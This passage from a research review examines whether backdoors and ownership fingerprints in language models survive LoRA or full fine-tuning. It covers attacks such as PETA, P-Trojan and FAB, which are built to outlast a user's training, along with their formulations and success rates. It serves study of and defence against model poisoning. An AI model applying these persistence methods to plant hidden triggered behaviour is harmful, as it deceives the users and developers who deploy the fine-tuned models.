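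The simplest remedy is to plant each backdoor once with an adapter and once with full fine-tuning, then run the same removal on both models. idacy, in *mo-degrad organisms*, has released suitable versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which have the same triggers and harmless planted behaviors but were built with either a merged rank-64 adapter or full fine-tuning. Other versions had the triggered examples mostly early or mostly late in training. These would help test whether a backdoor is easier to remove when the model learned it last.

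## Backdoors built to outlast later fine-tuning

Most of the attackers described so far trained a trigger into the model without trying to make it survive later fine-tuning. Others plan for the user's fine-tuning, as do model owners who plant harmless backdoors, called fingerprints, to prove ownership later. An attacker can simulate the user's fine-tuning while planting the backdoor, or choose a trigger that training on clean data strengthens.

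### PETA: rehearsing the user's training

Hong and Wang (2023), in *Fewer is More*, designed an attack called PETA for users who fine-tune with LoRA or another parameter-efficient method. The attacker attaches an adapter to the model and alternates between two kinds of training. One trains only the adapter on clean data, as the user will. The other trains only the model's own weights, on a mixture of triggered and clean examples. If θ stands for the model's weights and δ for the adapter's, the attacker looks for the θ that minimizes

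L_attack(θ, δ*(θ)), where δ*(θ) is the δ that minimizes L_clean(θ, δ)

The backdoor therefore has to work alongside an adapter that has learned the clean task. At the end, the attacker discards the adapter and releases θ, and the user trains a new adapter on it.

Hong and Wang tested PETA on RoBERTa-base, with adapters that amounted to 0.5% of the weights. The tasks were film reviews (SST-2), offensive posts on social media (OffensEval) and news topics (AG News). After the user's LoRA training, the attack success rates (ASRs, in percent) were:

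| Trigger | SST-2 | OffensEval | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Writing style | 96.2 | 91.8 | 33.2 |
| Syntactic | 95.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |

On AG News, LoRA clearly suppressed most of the writing-style backdoor's effect but left the backdoor intact in the frozen weights. When Hong and Wang detached the adapter and kept only the trained output layer, the ASR rose from 33.2% to 99.7%.

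It is less clear how much the rehearsal helps against LoRA. Hong and Wang suggest it makes the backdoor and the adapter "orthogonal", so training one doesn't disturb the other. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, ordinary word and sentence triggers trained without rehearsal still had ASRs of 84% or more after LoRA on both sentiment tasks.

The attacker may also wrongly guess which fine-tuning method the user will choose. Hong and Wang tested this case on SST-2 with the writing-style trigger. Besides LoRA, they used an older kind of adapter, which inserts small new layers into the model, and prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors for each layer to attend to.

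| Attacker prepared for | User trained with | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Inserted layers | 96.6% | 90.6% |
| Inserted layers | LoRA | 96.7% | 91.2% |
| LoRA | Prefix tuning | 96.2% | 82.4% |
| Inserted layers | Prefix tuning | 93.3% | 80.2% |
| Prefix tuning | LoRA | 25.5% | 92.2% |
| Prefix tuning | Inserted layers | 39.2% | 91.5% |

If the attacker guesses the fine-tuning method wrong, a backdoor prepared for LoRA keeps almost all of its effect, while one prepared for prefix tuning loses most of it. The fifth row is also evidence against the capacity explanation, because an ordinary LoRA adapter, trained on clean data with no special loss, disabled most of a backdoor and still reached 92% accuracy.

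A wrong guess about the user's training data can also weaken the attack. In the main tests, the attacker prepared the backdoor using the same clean examples that the user later trained on, an assumption that favors the attacker. When the attacker prepared with SST-2 and the user trained on IMDb film reviews, the attack success rate was only 20.1%.

Hong and Wang's comparison includes full fine-tuning on clean data for two other attacks, but not for PETA itself. After full fine-tuning, layerwise poisoning, which Li, Song and colleagues aimed at the first layers, had an ASR of 66.9% on SST-2 and almost 100% on the other two tasks. POR had an ASR of 31.4% on SST-2 and 17.8% on AG News, compared with 100% on both after plain LoRA in the tests of Obliviate. This is the usual gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA, although the two teams used different triggers and scored success differently.

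Hong and Wang also tried a defense partway between LoRA and full fine-tuning. They removed the adapters from some upper layers and trained those layers' own weights instead. For the syntactic trigger on SST-2, unfreezing the last three layers lowered the ASR from 95.8% to 74.8%, and the lowest ASR from unfreezing whole layers was about 56%. Unfreezing only the attention weights of a single layer lowered it further. These results fit the reach explanation, that LoRA fails because it can't edit the poisoned weights, but training those weights directly may also have changed the model more.

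### P-Trojan: making clean training help the backdoor

P-Trojan, an attack by Cui and colleagues, exploits the gradient overlap in Kurita and colleagues' formula, which attackers usually keep small by choosing rare words as triggers. The attacker chooses a trigger that makes the gradients of the clean task and the backdoor agree as closely as possible, so that clean training strengthens the backdoor. The attacker then poisons the model in the ordinary way. The cosine similarity between the gradients was 0.60 for a P-Trojan trigger and 0.20 for a rare-word trigger (BadNet).

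They support this with a bound on the backdoor's loss after clean training. If c is the cosine similarity and Δ is the size of the change in the weights, then

loss after ≤ loss before + (β/2)Δ² − vGcΔ

where β limits how sharply the loss curves, G limits the size of the gradients and v is a positive constant. They conclude that with perfect alignment (c = 1), clean training can't raise the backdoor's loss. That doesn't follow for large updates, because the Δ² term eventually outgrows the other one. The bound rules out an increase only if

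Δ ≤ 2vGc/β

Raising c from 0.20 to 0.60 triples this safe range, but a large enough update could still erase the backdoor. So the size of the update matters even for an attack designed around direction.

The proof also has a gap. Cui and colleagues measure the gradients at the model's final layer and assume that changing a weight moves the final vectors of clean and triggered inputs in the same way, which needn't be true. In their own results, final-layer alignment seems to be an imperfect guide to how clean training affects a backdoor. The rare-word trigger's similarity of 0.20 is positive, so clean training should have strengthened that backdoor slightly, but its ASR fell from 100% to 70%.

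The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights and Llama-3.2-1B. The attacker added triggers to 2,000 SST-2 reviews, 40% of the training set, and taught the model to answer them with "sorry, I cannot answer that." The user then ran a clean-up round on clean SST-2 reviews. The ASRs (in percent) before and after the clean-up were:

| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
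|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100 → 70 | 46 → 0 | 87 → 4 |
| Trigger optimized only to work at release | 100 → 91 | 100 → 4 | 100 → 77 |
| BadEdit | 69 → 48 | 53 → 54 | 49 → 53 |
| P-Trojan | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

The rare-word backdoors kept 70%, 0% and 4.6% of their initial success, and P-Trojan kept all of it. The rare words are a weak comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where they worked less than half the time before clean-up. The triggers in the second row are a better control because they were also optimized, but for immediate success instead of gradient alignment, and they started at 100% ASR on every model. Clean-up cut their ASR to 4% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is good evidence that gradient alignment contributes something beyond a well-chosen trigger.

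The BadEdit row may be very weak evidence that the backdoor persists. *BadEdit* (2024) introduced an attack that edits a model's weights directly, using only 15 examples. Its planted answer on SST-2 is the ordinary label "Negative", and Cui and colleagues kept that setup. About half of all SST-2 reviews are negative, so if Cui and colleagues counted every test review, a model with no working backdoor would also have an ASR of around 50%. An ASR that stayed near 50% through every round of training would then look like perfect persistence. They report no ASR for a clean model, which could settle this. In BadEdit's own tests, the ASR after clean fine-tuning on SST-2 was 100% for GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights) and 89.3% for GPT-J (6 billion), compared with almost zero for clean models. P-Trojan's results don't have this problem, because a clean model would hardly ever respond to a film review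 with that refusal.

Clean-up on the attacked task may be close to the best case for an attacker using P-Trojan, because the attacker chose the trigger to agree with that task's gradients. Cui and colleagues describe it as the worst case for the attacker, but training on a different task is a harder test of whether the backdoor survives.

### Full updates, replay and partial freezing

After the clean-up round, Cui and colleagues trained the P-Trojan version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on math word problems (GSM8K) and short Python tasks (MBPP) in three ways. A plain full update trained every weight on the new tasks alone. Replay also trained every weight but mixed in 2,000 clean SST-2 reviews, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an old task. The third method froze part of the model. The results (in percent) were:

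| Later training | ASR | SST-2 accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | MBPP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full update | 67 | 80.8 | 46 | 45.8 |
| Full update with replay | 100 | 87.8 | 41 | 46.2 |
| Partial freezing | 100 | 95.0 | 58.2 | 9.8 |

None of these runs used LoRA, and freezing layers is not a substitute for it. The freezing run used the method from *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), which keeps the input embeddings and bottom layers fixed and trains the upper layers in full. LoRA usually changes every layer but restricts each change to low rank. The freezing run therefore tests whether it matters which layers are trained, but not whether rank matters.

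On that narrower point, the result fits the reach explanation, because the backdoor lost a third of its success when training could change the bottom layers and none when they were frozen. But the frozen model also learned far less Python (9.8% against 45.8%), so it may have changed less overall. *Spurious Forgetting* reports the same trade-off for ordinary knowledge. Freezing the bottom layers raised a model's accuracy on an earlier task from 11% to 44%, but freezing more of them slowed learning of the new task. Freezing six layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat also preserved most of its original safety training, with a jailbreak rate of 1.2% after further training instead of 99.8%. Freezing seems to protect whatever the model learned earlier, including a backdoor.

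The replay run shows that a backdoor's survival doesn't depend only on which weights training can change. Training could change every weight, just as in the plain full update, but the ASR was still 100%. The only stated difference was that the replay run included 2,000 clean reviews that never contained the trigger. Luong and Chen expect full fine-tuning to forget more than LoRA because it overwrites the poisoned weights directly, but being able to overwrite them did not remove the backdoor in this run.

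P-Trojan's design could explain this, since practicing sentiment classification should also strengthen a backdoor whose gradient aligns with the gradient for that task. Replay might also work more simply, by restoring the skill the backdoor depends on. Accuracy on SST-2 fell and recovered along with the ASR. But replay doesn't protect every backdoor. In Llama-3.2-1B, the ASR of the trigger optimized only for release fell from 77% to 29% during the math and code stage, even with replayed reviews.

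Replay also qualifies the paper's headline claim of over 99% persistence. The main results after math and code were 99% to 100% on all three models, but Cui and colleagues describe that stage as using replay. Without replay, persistence on Qwen2.5-1.5B was 67%. Another run, with math and code before the clean-up, had ASRs of 99% and then 98%, but they don't say whether it included replay.

P-Trojan would probably survive LoRA as well. Early in training, an adapter's updates follow a randomly compressed version of the full gradient. This compression roughly preserves the angle between two gradients, more accurately at higher ranks, so an adapter trained on sentiment data should also tend to reinforce the backdoor. This is an inference, and testing it would require repeating the three-way comparison with a LoRA condition.

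The evidence for P-Trojan is also narrow in other ways. The largest model had 1.5 billion weights, and every trigger was a short string at the end of the prompt. Varying the task made little difference, since the ASR stayed at 100% both for a backdoor planted through math problems and for one that the user trained further on a five-label sentiment task. But Cui and colleagues don't report results for a range of learning rates, and the learning rate strongly affected removal in the sleeper-agent experiments. Every ASR is a whole percentage, which suggests about 100 test inputs per figure. If so, the 67% has a margin of error of about nine points. BadActs, a defense that looks for unusual internal activity, could detect the backdoor. It flagged 99% of triggered inputs, along with 10% of clean ones.

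### When fine-tuning is the trigger

An attacker can also use the user's own training to switch the bad behavior on. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) lists several attacks of this kind, including one that aligns clean and malicious gradients and one that hides a backdoor in layers the user is expected to freeze. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models with a method called FAB. Like PETA, FAB simulates clean fine-tuning, but it trains the released model to behave normally before fine-tuning and badly afterwards, even when the input contains no trigger.

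In one test, the planted behavior was to mention McDonald's in answers to unrelated questions. Llama-3.2-1B did this in 0.3% of its answers at release. After clean fine-tuning on medical questions, code or math, the rates (in percent) were:

| User's training | Medical questions | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, learning rate 0.00005 | 43.6 | 12.7 | 26.1 |
| Full, learning rate 0.00001 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
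| Full, learning rate 0.0001 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| LoRA | 8.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 |

LoRA was much safer than full fine-tuning at the standard learning rate, which reverses the usual pattern. Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust to LoRA, but the planted behavior never appeared at a meaningful rate on code.

The size of the weight change could explain most of the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The experiments seem to have changed one setting at a time, which would mean that LoRA also ran at a learning rate of 0.00005, a low rate for an adapter. Full fine-tuning at a fifth of that rate gave results close to LoRA's. Similarly, the planted behavior appeared in only 0.6% of answers after a little random noise was added to each layer's weights, but in 99.1% after four times as much. The behavior appears once the weights have moved far enough from the released ones, and a gentle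 LoRA run may not move them that far. For the same reason, such a run would leave an ordinary backdoor in place.

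## Ownership fingerprints under LoRA and full fine-tuning

A company that releases a model under a license may later suspect that someone else's product is a fine-tuned copy. To prepare for this, some owners plant a fingerprint, a harmless backdoor that makes the model give a particular answer to a secret prompt, called a key. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several such methods. Li and colleagues point out that one of them, LoRA-FP, works much like an attack that spreads backdoors through shared adapters.

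A fingerprint has to survive the customer's fine-tuning, and the owner can't choose whether the customer uses LoRA or updates every weight. So some designers test their fingerprints against both methods, using generative language models with several billion weights.

### Rare words, long keys and dialogue

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the method for generative models. The owner makes up ten keys, each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens followed by the word "FINGERPRINT", and trains the model to answer all of them with the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training set has 60 examples, the ten keys plus 50 ordinary instructions, and training a 13-billion-parameter model on it takes about a minute. The fingerprint success rate is the share of keys that still produce the right answer, which makes it equivalent to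 an attack success rate (ASR).

The researchers fingerprinted eleven models and then fine-tuned them for three passes over 15,000 to 73,000 ordinary instructions or conversations. Afterward, the rare word "cf" had a success rate of 0% on ten models and 6% on the other. The sentence "I watched this 3D movie" succeeded 14% to 30% of the time. The long keys, planted by full fine-tuning, succeeded 32% to 44% of the time on ten models and 78% on the other.

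This is surprising if rare triggers survive because clean training doesn't affect them. The researchers suggest that a short trigger gives the model too little to connect reliably with the answer, especially when fine-tuning can change how the model represents those few tokens. But the models also had trouble learning the short triggers initially, so the low final rates don't show how much fine-tuning erased. Length also doesn't fully explain the results, since on Llama-2-7B a key consisting only of the word "FINGERPRINT" had a success rate of 38%, compared with 44% for the long keys.

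One version of the fingerprint kept a 100% success rate on every model, but the test was unusually easy. To check ownership, the owner combines the word embeddings from the customer's model with the original model's other weights and a private adapter. This discards everything the customer changed outside the embeddings. LoRA on the attention layers doesn't change the embeddings, so the check always succeeds.

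A later version, which an owner can check by querying the customer's model, provides a better test. The researchers wrote the keys as a dialogue and trained the model only on the answer, not on the random text of the key. On Llama-2-7B, the fingerprint's success rate after fine-tuning rose from an average of 44% to 100% on all three datasets. Across four models and three datasets, it averaged 97.9% after full fine-tuning and 100% after LoRA. The difference comes entirely from one Amber-7B model, whose success rate fell to 75% after full fine-tuning. The way the owner planted the fingerprint therefore affected its survival far more than whether the customer used LoRA or full fine-tuning.

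The researchers in the same paper also measured how far public models derived from Llama-2-7B had moved from the original weights, which is useful for assessing the size explanation. The average distance per layer was 0.7 to 9.1 for three LoRA models and 1.5 to 189 for eight fully fine-tuned ones. Four of those eight had moved less than the LoRA model that moved furthest, so full fine-tuning doesn't always change the weights more than LoRA does.

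### Five fingerprints under both kinds of training

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FPEdit*, compared five fingerprints on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-J-6B. Their method, FPEdit, edits the weights directly so that the model gives odd answers to short phrases, such as "MICROSOFT" for "MODEL OWNER". "Direct" plants the same phrases by ordinary full fine-tuning. UTF builds its keys and answers from tokens that the model rarely saw in its original training. ProFlingo searches for strange text that makes the unmodified model answer a question wrongly.

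They then trained each model for three passes over Alpaca-GPT4 (52,000 examples), ShareGPT (15,000) or Dolly (15,000). They sampled ten answers to each key and counted those that began with the right response. The average success rates (in percent) were:

| Fingerprint | Before fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPEdit | 100 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 93.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
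| Direct | 72.8 | 78.0 | 74.3 |
| ProFlingo (two models) | 73.6 | 38.0 | 66.8 |
| UTF | 89.5 | 25.0 | 33.4 |

The sturdiest fingerprint's rates under full fine-tuning and LoRA differ by about one percentage point, but both are so close to 100% that there was little room for a larger gap. Among the weaker fingerprints, more of ProFlingo and UTF survived LoRA, while more of Instructional Fingerprinting survived full fine-tuning.

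The gap for Direct is probably a mistake in the table, because its three rates for Mistral-7B after full fine-tuning (66.3%, 86.3% and 91.3%) are identical to those for Instructional Fingerprinting. Direct has ten keys, each tested ten times, so its rates should be whole percentages. The fractional rates are possible for Instructional Fingerprinting, which had eight keys in this test. Without Mistral, Direct averages 76.9% after full fine-tuning and 76.6% after LoRA.

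UTF's averages combine results that were nearly all or nothing. Its success rate was 100% on Llama-2 and zero on Mistral and GPT-J after both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Only Llama-3 showed a difference between the two methods, with 0% after full fine-tuning and an average of 34% after LoRA. UTF had lowered Llama-2's average benchmark score by only about one point, compared with 7 to 17 points for the other models. Later training may have changed those models more because they had more to relearn. But Direct lowered Llama-3's score by almost 11 points, and the Direct fingerprint still worked about three-quarters of the time.

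Instructional Fingerprinting is the clearest exception to the usual finding that LoRA preserves backdoors better than full fine-tuning. On Llama-2, the fingerprint worked 81% of the time before fine-tuning, 74% after full fine-tuning and 47% after LoRA. LoRA also preserved less of the fingerprint than full fine-tuning on GPT-J, but more on Mistral. Llama-3 stayed at 100% with both methods.

ProFlingo's success rate is a rough measure of how much each method changed the models, since it depends entirely on the model still responding to strange text as it did before fine-tuning. The rate was higher after LoRA than after full fine-tuning in all six comparisons. On Llama-2, it averaged 73% after LoRA and 47% after full fine-tuning, almost the reverse of the figures for Instructional Fingerprinting. LoRA therefore disturbed the model's responses to strange text less but erased more of the planted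 fingerprint, which is hard to explain by the size of the change alone. Wang and colleagues don't give the rank or learning rate of these LoRA runs, so it is unclear how aggressive the training was.

### Why an edited fingerprint lasts

FPEdit changes one MLP matrix in each of five or six layers. Let W be that matrix, k\* the vector it receives when the input is a key, and v\* the output that would lead the model to the chosen answer. The method solves for a small edit Δ such that

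(W + Δ)k\* ≈ v\*, while Δk ≈ 0 for the vectors k that ordinary text produces

Wang and colleagues credit FPEdit's durability to the edit being so localized. The gradient suggests a more specific reason. In plain gradient descent, one token of clean text changes W by

−η g kᵀ

where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. This changes how W responds to inputs along k, which are the directions Δ avoids. Clean training should therefore leave the edit nearly untouched, even though it can change every entry of the matrix. It could still disturb the fingerprint by changing earlier layers, so that the key no longer arrives as k\*. Wang and colleagues didn't measure either effect.

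The results fit this version of the signal explanation better than they fit capacity or reach. Full fine-tuning could change the edited matrices directly and had enough free parameters to undo the edit, yet the fingerprint still worked 98.3% of the time. In another test on 69,000 finance instructions, the success rate was 96% to 100% after full fine-tuning and 100% after LoRA on all four models. FPEdit also doesn't depend on bizarre triggers. By a language model's measure, its phrases are about as natural as ordinary instructions, whereas the keys in Instructional Fingerprinting look like gibberish.

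### Planting the fingerprint with an adapter

The way the owner plants a fingerprint can decide whether LoRA erases it. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints*, planted the Instructional Fingerprinting keys in WizardMath-7B, a math model derived from Llama-2-7B, in three ways. They used full fine-tuning, a LoRA adapter trained on WizardMath itself, and a LoRA adapter trained on Llama-2-7B and then merged into WizardMath. They then trained every version with LoRA for two passes over ordinary data. The final success rates (in percent) were:

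| Later LoRA training | Planted by full fine-tuning | Planted by LoRA on WizardMath | Planted by LoRA on Llama-2, then merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 3,000 examples | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Alpaca, 10,000 examples | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Dolly, 3,000 examples | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Dolly, 10,000 examples | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| ShareGPT, 3,000 examples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ShareGPT, 6,000 examples | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LoRA-planted backdoors were also weaker in the tests of fifteen backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. But on Mistral-7B-v0.3-Instruct, a fingerprint planted directly with LoRA kept a success rate of 100% after later training on Alpaca and 80% to 100% after Dolly. Xu and colleagues don't make clear whether this training continued the fingerprint's own adapter, the condition in which the fifteen Llama backdoors were easiest to remove.

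The ShareGPT results matter more for the main question because ordinary LoRA training on 3,000 conversations, with no special loss, disabled a fingerprint that full fine-tuning had planted. This may be because the ShareGPT data was multilingual, as it was in the original Instructional Fingerprinting experiments, where Alpaca and Dolly were in English. Multilingual training text could have contained many of the Chinese and Japanese characters in the keys, giving clean training more overlap with the fingerprint. But in Wang and colleagues' LoRA runs on Llama-2, more of this fingerprint survived training on ShareGPT (65%) than on Alpaca-GPT4 (42.5%) or Dolly (32.5%), so the choice of dataset doesn't have a consistent effect.

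LoRA adapters can also be used to remove fingerprints on purpose. Xu and colleagues cite MEraser, which does this without knowing the keys by training adapters on deliberately mismatched data. Wang and colleagues tried it on FPEdit with rank 16. The fingerprint's success rate fell from 100% to 81% after ten passes and 77% after thirty, then stayed there through fifty. They didn't repeat the attempt with full fine-tuning, so the plateau could reflect either the adapter's limits or FPEdit's resistance to removal.

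### Planting thousands of fingerprints

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted up to 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B. Each fingerprint pairs a key in ordinary English with an answer that is a plausible but unlikely next word under the original model. To choose the answer, they rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the top tokens that together account for 80% of the probability, and pick at random from the next three.

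After fine-tuning on Alpaca, 77% of the fingerprints still worked when the owner had planted 1,024 of them, and just over 60% when the owner had planted 8,192. This is probably because the model learned each one less firmly when there were more of them. Nasery and colleagues found that the average probability of the planted answer fell as they added fingerprints, so more of them were already close to failing before the customer fine-tuned the model.

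Limiting how much planting could change the model made a larger difference. To protect ordinary skills, Nasery and colleagues repeatedly pulled the weights back toward the original model and mixed in its own text. Without these measures, 97.1% of 1,024 fingerprints survived instead of 77%, but the model's average benchmark score was three points lower. The choice of answer mattered even more. With the measures in place, only 8.9% survived when the answers were random words. All of these fingerprints went through the same later training, so the survival rate depends as much on how firmly the owner planted the backdoor as on how well fine-tuning removes it. The main experiments did not test LoRA.

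Larger models didn't clearly retain fingerprints better. Nasery and colleagues also tested Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. With 1,024 fingerprints, these smaller models retained more of them than the 8-billion-parameter model did. With 8,192, even the smallest retained close to half. FPEdit also worked on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a success rate of 98% before LoRA training and 98% to 99% afterwards.

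Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Fingerprint*, trained a separate network that takes a description of a fingerprint and produces rank-8 LoRA weights that plant it. They report that 146 of 150 fingerprints, across 15 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, survived three passes of later training. They conclude that larger models are more resistant, but two of the four lost fingerprints were in 7-billion-weight models.

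Chen and colleagues also define survival leniently. They compare 100 answers to the key with 100 answers to a prompt without it, and count the fingerprint as working if the two sets differ significantly in their similarity to the planted answer. If all the other answers scored zero, four correct answers out of 100 would be enough to pass, so a fingerprint could lose most of its effect and still count as intact. They don't say whether the later training used LoRA or updated every weight, so we can't use these results to compare the two.

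### How fingerprints differ from an attacker's backdoor

The designers of these fingerprints chose keys, answers and planting methods that would last. Many backdoor attacks are not designed this way, and Cui and colleagues found that representative ones lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning. Attacks designed to survive the user's training, such as P-Trojan, can do much better. Fingerprints are more like these attacks than like those that simply mix triggers into the training data.

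The customers in these tests also trained fairly lightly, on at most 73,000 examples and often far fewer. Wang and colleagues report no results at other learning rates, although tripling the rate greatly changed how quickly LoRA suppressed sleeper agents.

A fingerprint also has to work on fewer inputs than most backdoors. It needs only a few memorized answers to exact prompts, whereas a poisoned sentiment classifier has to mislabel almost any review that contains the trigger. FPEdit restricts the inputs furthest, computing k\* from the key alone, with no text before it, because the owner will always send the key by itself. An attacker's trigger usually appears in the middle of someone else's text, where the matrix would receive a different vector and the edit might not work even before fine-tuning.
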